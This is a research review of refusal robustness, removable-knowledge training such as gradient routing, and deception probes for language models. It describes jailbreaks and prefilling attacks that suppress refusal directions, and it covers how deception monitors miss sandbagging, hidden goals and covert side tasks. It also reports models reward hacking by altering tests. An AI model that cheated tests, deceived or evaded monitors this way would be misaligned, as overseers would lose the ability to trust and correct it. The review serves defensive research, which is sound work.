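On Gemma2-9B, FlipAttack still succeeded 21.5% of the time after fail-closed training, down from 82%, while the other five attacks succeeded between 0.1% and 3% of the time. The FlipAttack result alone accounts for about 44% of the method's 1.6% average attack success rate across all models and attacks. Both DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training reduced FlipAttack's success on Gemma2-9B to zero, so the model can learn to resist it. Coalson and Hong think the result may be an outlier, because the larger Qwen2.5-14B complied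 only 3% of the time.

An experiment on another version of Gemma2-9B, which had a different kind of refusal training, suggests how such a failure can happen. FlipAttack still succeeded against this version 82% of the time, and it reduced activation along the model's refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction while the model was answering stopped the attack completely, whereas adding a random vector of the same size left its success rate at 80%. In this version, suppressing one direction explains nearly all of the attack's success. The same experiment on the fail-closed version would help show whether FlipAttack suppresses all of that version's refusal directions or bypasses them in some other way.

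In the fail-closed Llama3-8B, one jailbreak weakened each of the first five directions by 10–15%. Two others weakened the first two by 53–58% and the next three by 25–45%. Since these attacks weakened all five directions together, the directions are not fully independent. Coalson and Hong conclude that no attack suppresses every direction at once, but this is true only of complete suppression.

Suppose each of the five directions normally adds 4 to a refusal score with a threshold of 3. If a jailbreak weakens two of them by 58% and the other three by 45%, the first two add about 1.7 each and the others 2.2 each. None now reaches the threshold alone, but the model still refuses because they total about 10. The refusal therefore depends on several weakened signals adding up, not on one direction escaping the attack. A stronger attack on whatever the five have in common could bring the total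 below the threshold.

Fail-closed training protects less well against prefilling attacks, which require more access to the model than a prompt does. It reduced their average success from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, and to at most 5.5% in three of them. But they still succeeded 83.5–87.5% of the time on Llama3-8B, even though that model refused 99% of harmful requests with ten directions removed. Xie, Zhang and colleagues observe that ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer. If all of Llama3-8B's refusal mechanisms act mainly at that point, they share a weakness that extra directions can't fix.

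### Directions with almost no activation

Fail-closed training found ten directions in Llama3-8B, but only the first five were clearly active on harmful requests. Their average cosine similarity with the model's activations was 0.07 to 0.08 on those requests and at most 0.03 on harmless ones. For directions six to ten, the average was close to zero.

Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds teach the model to refuse through nonlinear mechanisms, which a search for directions can't capture. The search could also produce weak directions because it looks for a single direction that strongly affects refusal in the current model, and a model that already has several redundant ones may not have any whose removal weakens refusal much.

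The test for a new direction is also lenient. A candidate of length 1 counts as new if the part of it outside the earlier directions is longer than 0.00001, so a direction could be almost entirely a mixture of earlier ones and still pass. The researchers subtract any overlap with earlier directions before measuring activation, so what remains of a near-duplicate might show almost no activation.

The later directions still show some activity. Eight of the ten directions in Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B, and seven in Gemma2-9B, were reliably more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones. But adding a direction reduced compliance with harmless requests below 50% for only three directions in Llama3-8B, four in Gemma2-2B and two in Gemma2-9B. These smaller numbers are a better guide to how many strong directions the models have.

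The number of training rounds doesn't equal the number of refusal mechanisms. In Gemma2-2B, safety stopped improving after about seven rounds, so the last three may have added little. But Llama3-8B still refuses with all ten directions removed, so it must have at least one other mechanism. Researchers don't know where that mechanism is, and a probe for the ten known directions could miss it.

### Fine-tuning remains untested

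Anyone with a model's weights can also fine-tune it to comply with harmful requests. Xie, Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks from their study of DeepRefusal. The tests of attention-head dropout, distributed safety alignment and fail-closed alignment do not include fine-tuning either. They cover various combinations of jailbreaks and the removal of heads, neurons or directions.

A model that passes removal tests may still stop refusing after fine-tuning. Removing ten directions disables only those ten. Fine-tuning on harmful answers keeps changing the weights for as long as the model refuses, so it can weaken one mechanism after another without anyone finding them. It may also weaken several at once if they share a later stage. Extra mechanisms might slow this down, but none of these experiments measured by how much.

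Zhao, Zhang and colleagues note that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety, so developers also need to know how it affects a fail-closed model. Researchers could fine-tune a fail-closed model and the original model on the same harmless data, then compare how many training steps each takes to stop refusing harmful requests. Removing the known refusal directions at several points during training would show whether the backup mechanisms disappear before the model starts to comply.

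## Training a model to keep a concept in one known place

Redundant mechanisms can keep a model refusing when one of them fails, but hazardous knowledge is easier to remove if it is all in one place. Finding where a trained model stores that knowledge is hard, because a search can miss a backup that stays inactive until the main source fails. Unlearning often hides the knowledge without destroying it. Some researchers therefore choose a location in advance and train the model to store the concept there, so that they can later remove the concept by deleting the location.

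This works only if the rest of the network holds no second copy. It is harmless only if the location holds nothing else.

The main alternative to keeping a concept in one place is data filtering, which removes hazardous text before training. Filtering depends on good labels, which are expensive for a large dataset. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, so using it means discarding over 8% of the training data. A filtered model also can't help trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. If the concept is instead kept in a removable part of the model, a developer can give those users a version that still has that part.

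### Gradient routing

During training, a network adjusts its parameters after each batch of examples. The gradient gives the direction and size of the adjustment that would reduce the error, and normally every example can change every parameter. Gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*, limits which parameters an example can change. In simplified form, the update for parameter θᵢ on example x is

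$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\, m_i(x)\, \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial \theta_i}$$

where L is the error, η the learning rate and mᵢ(x) the mask. A mask of 1 allows the update and a mask of 0 blocks it. The mask affects only learning, so the model still uses the whole network to make its prediction.

To make a capability removable, Cloud and colleagues use three steps:

1. *Expand.* Add new neurons to some of the layers.
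2. *Route.* Train the model from scratch. On labelled hazardous text, reduce or block learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the new neurons do most of it. Train on all other text as usual.
3. *Ablate.* Delete the new neurons, then train briefly on harmless text to repair the damage.

The test used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The stories treated as "hazardous" were the 20% that mentioned forests, trees or woodland. When every such story was labeled, filtering was the most robust to retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict forest stories than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 of those stories. Gradient routing also worsened performance on the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text routed.

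### Absorption

Filtering fails when labels are missing because the model learns from every hazardous document the filter misses. With gradient routing, the model also trains on those documents, and no mask stops it from storing what it learns anywhere in the network. Cloud and colleagues attribute gradient routing's better result to an effect they call absorption. The labelled examples create useful features in the chosen region, and those features also help predict related text that has no label. That leaves less error to correct, so training puts less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

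A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model predicts hazardous text perfectly when an internal score reaches 4. The chosen region contributes a to the score and the rest of the network contributes b. Each example raises whatever it is allowed to update in proportion to the remaining error, 4 − a − b. Labelled examples raise only a, while unlabelled ones raise a and b equally. If a fraction f of the examples have labels and they arrive in random order, training ends with

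$$b = 4 \times \frac{1-f}{2-f}$$

With half the examples labelled, a is 2.67 and b is 1.33, so deleting the region lowers the score from 4 to 1.33. If a filter removed the labelled half instead, the model would still learn the full score of 4 from the unlabelled half, and there would be no region to delete. With only 10% labelled, b is 1.9. If all the labelled examples come first, a reaches 4 before the model sees any unlabelled ones, and b stays at 0.

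In this example, absorption leaves behind a fragment of the knowledge rather than a second copy that works alone. However, a fragment can still help later training recover the knowledge faster.

Cloud and colleagues also found signs of absorption in a 303-million-parameter language model. Wherever the next token was "California", they let only one entry of the residual stream receive gradients in layers 6 to 18. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. Adding a number to the entry made the model write about California.

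An older method, DEMix, did not show the effect. It uses one module for labelled hazardous text and another for all other text, and only one is active at a time. When labels were missing, deleting the hazardous module didn't remove the ability. This fits the explanation, since a module that is inactive on unlabelled text can't reduce the error there.

### Selective gradient masking

Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking. It reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer, and treats text in three ways:

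| Text | Active during prediction | Learns from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | Whole network | Reserved region only |
| Labelled harmless | Everything except the reserved region | Everything except the reserved region |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Whole network |

During training on labelled harmless text, the rest of the network learns to work without the region, so deleting the region does less damage. The method also computes all gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones, whereas Cloud and colleagues block gradients during the backward pass, which distorts learning in earlier layers as well.

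In the first experiment, researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, aiming to remove its knowledge of Spanish. They left varying amounts of the Spanish text unlabelled. With filtering, the model's error on Spanish fell sharply when even a little Spanish text got through. With selective gradient masking, the error fell much more slowly, and it was higher than with filtering or the original gradient routing whenever any labels were missing. The masked model was somewhat worse at English than the filtered one, but with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, masking removed more knowledge of Spanish than filtering did at the same level of English performance.

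To measure how much Spanish had reached the rest of the network, the researchers compared the model after deletion with ordinary models trained on known amounts of Spanish:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{\text{Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same error}}{\text{unlabelled Spanish tokens in training}}$$

In one run, the model's training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens, but its error matched that of an ordinary model trained with 965,000, so leakage was 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, although even the largest of these models is tiny.

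These figures may be too low. Deleting the region can make a model assign extremely low probabilities to all Spanish words, which raises its error even if it can still predict which Spanish word is likely to follow another. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main comparisons but not in the leakage measurements.

They also looked for absorption directly. After training a model with every Spanish story labelled, they turned off the masks and measured how strongly new examples would change each part of the network. Spanish examples would mostly change the reserved region, but they would change the other parameters almost as much as English examples would. This supports absorption, but it does not show that the rest of the network learned little Spanish, because the size of a change does not show what the model learns from it.

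### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

The second experiment used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. The target was biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers added no labelling errors, but the labels still had natural ones, because an article on medicine or chemistry can also contain biology. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

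The table converts each model's error into training compute. A penalty of 5% means an ordinary model could have reached the same error with 5% less compute. The penalty should be high for biology and low for everything else.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry, environment | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
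| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |

The filters have negative penalties for general knowledge because the researchers kept the length of training fixed, so filtered models spent more of their training on general articles. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology knowledge and preserved more knowledge of neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The weak filter preserved far more of that neighbouring knowledge and removed only slightly less biology. Which method is better depends on how dangerous the last few percent of the biology knowledge is.

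Another drawback matters if a developer wants to give the full model to trusted users. Before deletion, the model was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute, perhaps because so few parameters could learn from biology articles. Looser masking made the full model much better at biology and still allowed strong removal of that knowledge.

### Known and exclusive locations

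Sparse Concept Anchoring controls where a concept's activations lie, whereas gradient routing controls which parameters learn from an example. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested the method on a small autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. The input is a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue. The network encodes the colour as a vector of four numbers, scales the vector to length 1, and reconstructs the colour from the scaled vector. Red stands in for a concept that a developer might want to remove.

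For a colour x with encoding ẑ and reconstruction ŷ, training minimises

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda_{\text{sep}}\,\Omega_{\text{sep}} + \ell\,\lambda_{\text{red}}\,(1 - \hat{z}\cdot v)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises pairs of colours with nearly identical encodings, which spreads the colours out. The third applies only to samples labelled red, for which ℓ is 1 instead of 0, and is smallest when the encoding points along v = (1, 0, 0, 0). The λ values set the strength of each penalty.

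About 83 of the 96,064 training samples had a red label, and this was enough to place red on the first axis in all 60 training runs. Fraser and Wielopolski then tried to remove red in two ways. They projected out the red direction while the network ran, and they permanently deleted the axis by setting the weights into and out of it to zero. The table shows the increase in reconstruction error:

| Colour | Red direction projected out | Axis deleted | Axis deleted after keeping other colours off it |
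|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Cyan | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Lime, purple, white | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Projection suppressed red about as much as expected. If the network outputs middle grey for pure red, all three colour values are off by 0.5 and the mean squared error is 0.25. If it outputs a random colour instead, the expected error is about 0.33.

Deleting the axis also ruined cyan. The training had drawn red to the axis but hadn't kept other colours away, and cyan, red's opposite, had apparently ended up at the other end. If red is (1, 0, 0, 0) and cyan is (−1, 0, 0, 0), deleting the first number leaves the same vector for both. The paper's projection formula would also remove cyan's value on this axis, so the lack of damage to cyan under projection suggests that the researchers applied the formula only to encodings that pointed towards red.

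The location of red was therefore known but not exclusive. To make it exclusive, the researchers used five numbers instead of four and added two penalties for every sample, whatever its colour:

$$\max(0,\ \hat{z}\cdot v) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{z}_1^2$$

The first penalty pushes colours away from the red direction, and the second pushes them off the whole axis. Both are strong early in training, to clear the axis, and weaken later so that the labelled samples can pull red onto it. They need no extra labels. Deleting the axis after training removed red and left cyan intact.

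This result is less reliable than the table suggests, because Fraser and Wielopolski chose the most selective of the best models from 60 runs. They measured selectivity by how well a colour's similarity to red explained the damage to it, with 1 as a perfect score. Across all runs, selectivity averaged 0.95 (spread 0.02) for projection in the first design and 0.86 (spread 0.15) for deletion in the second.

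A language model can have the same problem. Cloud and colleagues trained a 0.7-billion-parameter model while routing 20 virology-related tokens, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the error by 1.69 nats on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text. Virology was in a known place, but much of the model's general ability depended on the same neurons. A short period of training on web text repaired most of the general damage.

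### Naming the harm before answering

Concept concentration changes the training data instead of the gradients or activations. It is meant to gather a concept into a few directions, where it is easier to find and remove, but it doesn't assign the concept to a chosen location.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?* They had found that models trained to refuse through small changes to their activations often failed against unfamiliar jailbreaks. When they plotted the activations, a curved boundary separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts, so removing a few directions would not cleanly remove harmfulness.

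The paper also presents a theorem that, in the general case, removing all information about harmfulness distorts the activations more than replacing each one with the average activation. As stated, this is too strong. Suppose harmfulness depends only on the first number in an activation, and the second number varies independently of it. Setting the first number to its average removes all the information about harmfulness and leaves the second unchanged. Removing a concept without other damage is difficult when it is entangled with the rest of what the model represents, but it is not impossible in general.

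To disentangle the concept of harmfulness, Yang, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the answers in the training data so that each begins with reasoning about which concepts the request involves and whether any are unsafe, followed by a refusal or help. For a question about how to evade the police, the new answer first identifies evading law enforcement as illegal. A model fine-tuned on such answers has to state the harm before it responds, which should encourage it to represent different kinds of harm similarly.

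The argument that this method gathers harmfulness into a linear subspace relies on a simplified model with one output for identifying harm and another for choosing the response. The researchers acknowledge that real language models don't have these separate outputs. In tests on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, the method made jailbreaks much less successful while preserving performance on maths and code.

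Those tests show that the models refuse more reliably, but not that harmfulness is represented only in the new subspace. A stricter test would erase the subspace and train a new nonlinear classifier on what remains. If the classifier could still recognise harmful requests, the model would have another representation of harm.

### Looking for a second copy

Cloud and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a small autoencoder that encoded each image of a handwritten digit as 32 numbers. They routed the digits 0–4 to one half of the encoding and 5–9 to the other. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5–9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. The new decoder makes this a strong test because it might have used information that the original decoder ignored.

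After the deletion in the colour experiment, the original decoder could not reconstruct red, but the experiment did not include a test of whether another decoder could. Fraser and Wielopolski warn that red inputs may produce unusually small numbers before the scaling step, which could reveal that the inputs were red.

The colour network also had no other place to hold a second copy, because all information about the input passes through the same four or five numbers. A transformer could keep a concept at its assigned location and also use a second copy that bypasses that location through the residual stream. Fraser and Wielopolski have not tested their method on transformers and list this as an open question.

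For language models, the usual test is relearning. After removing biology from the Wikipedia models, Shilov and colleagues trained them on an equal mix of biology and other articles until their biology error matched that of an ordinary model:

| Removal method | Training steps until biology returned |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 |
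| Strict filter | 350 |

Selective gradient masking took seven times as long to undo as RMU. If the rest of the network had held a hidden copy of most of the biology, the knowledge should have come back much sooner. The model's slightly worse general ability could explain part of the delay. In a comparison with less-trained filtered models of similar general ability, its relearning eventually matched that of the weakly filtered model. So it seems to retain about as much hidden biology as a model that never saw the biology articles. That amount need not be zero, because such a model can still learn biology from articles on other subjects.

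The earlier version of gradient routing did less well on this test. With every forest story labelled, it resisted retraining only about as well as RMU once Cloud and colleagues corrected for general damage. In their virology experiment, they repaired the model and then retrained it for 20 steps on two examples of hazardous biology text. Its error on such text remained 0.18 nats above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. This suggests that some of the virology knowledge had not come back, but retraining on two examples is a very weak attack.

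### Larger models

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) scaled gradient routing to five billion parameters in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Their method, GRAM, adds a small removable module to each layer for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can turn on any combination of modules for a given user. During training, text about a subject always updates that subject's module. In the main experiment, with 800 million parameters, the text also updates the shared network half the time, so GRAM isn't designed to keep a subject entirely out of the shared network.

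Roland and colleagues tested for hidden knowledge by turning off a module and fine-tuning the model on about half a million tokens from that module's subject. The model was about as hard to retrain on the subject as one trained on filtered data, whereas fine-tuning mostly reversed the effect of an unlearning method applied after training. The pattern held up to five billion parameters, though the two largest sizes had only one training run each. The researchers caution that much more fine-tuning would recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

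The researchers also trained models with labels on only half the data. After removal, GRAM's error on the removed subjects matched that of an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering. GRAM removed much more than filtering did, but a lot of ability remained. Some of it comes from general language skill that helps with any text, and the rest could be knowledge that ended up in the shared network.

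The largest experiments target behaviour rather than knowledge. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating. They froze a model's original weights and added two small sets of neurons, one of them removable. When an automatic monitor detected cheating, they trained only the removable set on that attempt. Otherwise they trained both sets.

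An eight-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic puzzles by returning an answer and code to test it, so it could cheat by changing the test. The monitor detected only one of three ways to cheat. Penalising detected cheating taught the model to cheat by an undetected method on about 26% of puzzles. With gradient routing, the model cheated on up to 38% of puzzles during training, but on only 1.6% after the researchers deleted the removable neurons. It had cheated on 4.7% before this training.

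This success doesn't depend on absorption. The model already earned high scores by cheating in the way the monitor could detect, so it never took up other methods, and the removable neurons had no undetected cheating to absorb. In smaller experiments with 135-million-parameter models, undetected cheating did occur during training, and deleting the neurons reduced it too. But when Ward and colleagues measured gradients in these smaller experiments, they didn't find the clear separation that Shilov and colleagues had reported. They consider their evidence for absorption weak, and Roland and colleagues haven't directly confirmed absorption either.

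Ward and colleagues also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding work. Half of the records contained cheating, and only a fifth of those had labels. They then removed the extra neurons and told the model to cheat on 99 new tasks. It cheated on none of them, while the original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30%.

The ability to cheat is still in the original weights, even though the cheating rate is zero. Those weights are frozen, and with them alone the model cheats on 30% of the tasks when told to cheat. The neurons that remain must therefore be suppressing the ability rather than deleting it. This result comes from a single training run.

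### What remains untested in large transformers

Selective gradient masking has been tested for relearning only at 254 million parameters, with Wikipedia biology in place of weapons knowledge. Shilov and colleagues measured prediction error because their models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities. They also expect that a user could get around the deletion by supplying the missing information in a prompt.

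Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation would survive the training that turns a language model into a chatbot. That training could strengthen the separation or teach the shared network some of what the modules hold. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it will.

Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation searches for backups of a concept, but the researcher must first know the concept's main source. Gradient routing would make this search easier because the developer chooses where that source is. Researchers could turn off a virology module and remove any backups that the search finds. If the model then needed many more training steps to relearn virology than it did with only the module turned off, the module had not been the only source.

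## Monitoring and steering one source or many

Developers can also read a safety feature with a probe while a model runs, for example to raise an alarm when the activations suggest deception, or change the feature by steering. Both should be easier when the feature has a single source. But many probes fail because they have learned the wrong signal, regardless of how many sources the feature has. The best place to read a feature can also be a poor place to change it.

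### Averaging away noise

A probe's reading varies for reasons unrelated to the feature, such as the topic or wording of the text. Averaging several probes reduces this noise only to the extent that their errors differ. If each probe's noise has standard deviation σ, and the noise in any two probes has correlation ρ, the average of k probes has noise

$$\sigma_k = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

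Suppose each probe reads 0 on average for honest answers and 2 for deceptive ones, with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The developer sets the alarm to go off for 1% of honest answers.

| Probes averaged | Deceptive answers detected |
|---|---|
| One | 37% |
| Six, correlation 0.5 | 61% |
| Any number, correlation 0.5 | At most 69% |
| Six, independent | 99.5% |

Probes at different layers of one model are unlikely to be independent, because the residual stream carries noise forward along with the signal. Errors overlap even between probes in different models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) compared probes that classify claims as true or false. With logistic probes, errors were positively correlated for every pair of models on every dataset. Choosing models from different families did not help. Both probes accepted 8.9% of false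 claims when the families differed and 8.4% when they were the same.

Combining layers can still help. *Linear Probe Accuracy Scales with Model Size and Benefits from Multi-Layer Ensembling* reports that it raised AUROC (also called AUC, where guessing gives 0.5) by 29% on a test about insider trading and by 78% on a test about lying under pressure. Part of the gain may come from not having to pick the right layer in advance, since the best layer varies between models and tasks.

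### A change of data

Adding more probes doesn't help if they all learn the same mistake from the same examples. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B could lie. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading tests, but only 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

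The missing information was in the activations. Yoo and Skapars used data from each test to train new probes on the 100 patterns that explained the most variation in the role-playing data. These probes scored between 0.869 and 0.950. They then looked for a smaller set of patterns on which a probe trained only on role-playing would transfer well. With about 15 patterns, the score on the harder insider trading test rose from 0.706 to 0.929, and with about 14, the score on sandbagging rose from 0.606 to 0.832.

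These scores are upper limits, because the search used labelled examples from the new tests. When a language model chose the patterns from descriptions alone, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. The experiment covers one layer of one model, but it shows that a probe can fail on new data even when a direction that works is available.

Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with many pairs of instructions to be honest or deceptive, then tested them on ten datasets:

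| Choice of probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single probe across datasets | 0.721 |
| Best probe for each dataset | 0.797 |

The last figure is probably too high, because the researchers selected each top probe by its test score, and the best of many probes will score well partly by luck. Even so, some gains were large. On one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe scored 0.374, so it usually rated honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe trained with instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697.

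A model may have several separate deception signals, or one signal that mixes with other features of each dataset. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) found partial overlap in Llama-3.1-70B between the directions for instructed deception and spontaneous deception, which the model commits without being told to. Their cosine similarity was about 0.5, compared with 0.01 by chance. Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified 98% of instructed cases correctly, while the best probe trained on instructed deception classified 89% of spontaneous cases correctly. Training on realistic, uninstructed lies may therefore produce a more general monitor.

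Probes can also learn to detect the subject of deception instead of the act. Apollo Research suspected this of its 2025 probe, which responded much more to honest answers in deception tests than to text unrelated to deception. Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that probes for cyberattack requests were less accurate when inputs were much longer than the training examples. New probe designs fixed that problem, but probes also needed varied training data to be broadly reliable. Pairing a probe with a second language model that checks the text gave the best accuracy while using little compute.

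### A second source that no probe has learned

Suppose a feature has two sources, A and B, but only A is active in the probes' training data. If A and B always act together in deployment, one probe for A is enough. If B acts alone, a probe that reads A will miss it, and so will six such probes.

Now suppose one of the six probes reads B, and the probes' noise is independent. When B alone is active, the average reading rises by only 0.33, and the alarm catches 7% of deceptive answers. If the highest of the six readings triggers the alarm instead, the developer has to raise the threshold to keep false alarms at 1%, and the alarm catches 18%. A single probe trained to read B would catch 37%. A general ensemble therefore protects poorly against a source that few of its probes can read.

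A dormant backup is even harder to monitor, since a probe may have no activity to learn from, and Gong and colleagues proved that scores computed from the intact model can fail to reveal it. If a developer steers the model by suppressing A and B takes over, a probe on A will stop detecting deception even though the model still deceives. The developer therefore needs to check the model's behaviour after steering, not just the reading at the steered location.

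In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) searched for additional deception directions by repeatedly training a probe and projecting out its direction. They found about 20 directions in a three-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. One source can produce several of these directions, so the totals don't show how many sources there are. For example, if a source adds (5, 0) to the activations and noisy data lead the probe to learn (0.8, 0.6), projecting out that direction leaves (1.8, −2.4). This remaining signal is 60% as long as the original, so the next probe finds a second direction for the same source. Boxo and colleagues didn't test whether any of the directions affect the model's behaviour.

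### Probes on working agents

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome narrow training data by using 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds, each labeled by whether the model said something that contradicted what it had reason to believe. They compared four designs, each using six layers. Two designs trained a probe at each layer and averaged the useful ones, while the other two read the layers jointly.

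The main test used AI agents instructed to complete a hidden side task while working for a user. On most of the larger models, the four designs had similar AUROCs. On Kimi K3, a large open model, the joint designs scored 0.98, compared with 0.89 for an average of linear probes and 0.94 for an average of small neural networks. A joint design can learn combinations of signals that an average would miss. But the joint probes also read many tokens, while the others read only one, so the gain may not come from combining layers.

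The best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, slightly above the 97.7% of the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was clearer at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3 did. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds for this rate on the test data, so the false-alarm rate could be higher in practice.

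Even a 1% false positive rate can be too high when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is harmful and a probe catches 90% of the harmful steps. In 100,000 steps, it will flag 90 harmful steps and 999 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be real. A second check on flagged steps can remove many false alarms, but the ten harmful steps that the probe missed will still go undetected.

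The same probes often detected when a model was falsely denying a hidden goal. For five of the eight models tested, all trained to have such goals, the AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7%. One model promoted a fictional cloud provider, but only when its instructions identified the user as a business customer. In that setting, the probe caught 94% of false denials with a 2% false alarm rate. When the instructions identified the user as being on the free tier, it flagged only 2% of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model's representation of the goal depends on which persona is active. A monitor may therefore have no representation of the goal to detect in one setting, even though the same weights can produce the harmful behaviour in another.

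### Training with a lie detector

A developer can also use a detector during training to help decide which answers the model should learn to prefer. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that this worked better for larger models when the detector was good. With a detector that flags 99% of deceptive responses, the rate of undetected deception was 34% for a Llama model with one billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. The trend was less consistent with weaker detectors. A detector's accuracy before training does not reliably predict its accuracy afterwards, because training can favour whatever deception the detector misses.

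### The gap between reading and control

A location that works well for reading a feature may not work well for steering the model. Tiwari and colleagues found little overlap between the features a truth probe reads and those a model uses to answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied a similar gap in Gemma 2 2B by asking it questions about invented places, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could perfectly separate invented places from real ones, yet the model often made up an answer.

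The researchers built one direction for detecting invented places and another for refusing to answer, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.12. A developer would have to push the activations 8.3 units along the detection direction to move them one unit along the refusal direction, and nearly all of that push would be perpendicular to the refusal direction. A second detection direction, calculated from the difference in mean activations, also separated invented places from real ones perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model invent more answers.

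Rotating the first detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised the similarity between the two to about 0.37. Steering along the rotated direction made the model refuse 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with more plausible invented names. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things.

Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between two directions can't predict whether steering will work, so a developer has to try it. In Gemma, one direction both detected and controlled whether the model put code formatting around its answers, but another detection direction, built from activations, was nearly perpendicular to it.

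The best token for detecting a feature can also differ from the best token for steering it. In Luikham's experiments, probes at the last token of the prompt barely detected spontaneous deception, with 53% balanced accuracy, while probes on the response reached 93%. But the most effective steering directions came from the last prompt token. Subtracting one of them made 97% of a small set of fabricated answers honest, compared with an average of 35% for random directions. This may be because activations before the answer influence whether the model will lie, while activations during the answer contain more evidence that it is lying.

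### Persona vectors

For some traits, one direction is useful for both monitoring and steering. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) calculated difference-in-means directions for traits such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Readings along a trait's direction helped predict when the trait would appear, and adding or subtracting that direction made the trait stronger or weaker.

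The vectors also tracked unwanted personality changes during fine-tuning. Subtracting a vector afterwards could reduce such a change, but it could also make the model less capable. Adding the vector during fine-tuning and removing it once training ended worked better. The added vector already pushes the model towards the trait, so training puts less pressure on the weights to do so.

An exploratory experiment from August 2026 suggests that the best layer for reading a trait may not be the layer that produces it. In a chat model with 28 layers, probes read sycophancy best at layer 21 and two other traits best at layer 20. Removal tests instead pointed to a group of attention components centred around layer 14. Removing nine attention heads and three blocks of neurons from the middle of the network reduced sycophantic answers from 97% to 78% and lowered accuracy on a control task by three percentage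 points.

The size of this gap is uncertain. The component with the largest effect on sycophancy was at layer 18, much closer to the best reading layer. The other two traits did not fall by more than the control at any layer, so there is little evidence of where they originate. Still, a developer who protected or edited only layers 20 and 21 would have missed most of the components that mattered for sycophancy.

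### Repairing a model that gives bad medical advice

In the same August 2026 work, the researcher tried to repair a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had been fine-tuned to give harmful medical advice. The researcher ran it alongside the original model and replaced the outputs of 17 attention heads with those from the original. The heads were in layers 12 to 19, and a search had selected them for their combined effect. Another language model then judged the answers to 36 new questions without being shown which method had produced them.

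| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
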